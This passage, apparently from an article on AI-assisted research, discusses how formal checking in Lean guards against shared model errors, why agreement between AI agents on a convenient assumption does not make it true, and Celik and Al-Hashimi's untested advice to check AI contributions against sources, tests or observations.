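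The chemists' method avoids part of this objection, because Lean checks the reasoning by fixed rules and doesn't share a language model's tendencies. The objection still applies to the assumptions. Two agents may choose the same convenient model of how fish spread through a lake, and their agreement wouldn't make it true. Celik and Al-Hashimi recommend that researchers pause before relying on an AI contribution, look for an objection that could change their decision, and check the claim against a source, a test or an observation. They have not yet tested whether this improves decisions. Anyone can check a doubtful assumption about the coffee with a thermometer. In the fish problem, a computer simulation supplied the survey results, but for a real lake somebody would have to do the survey.
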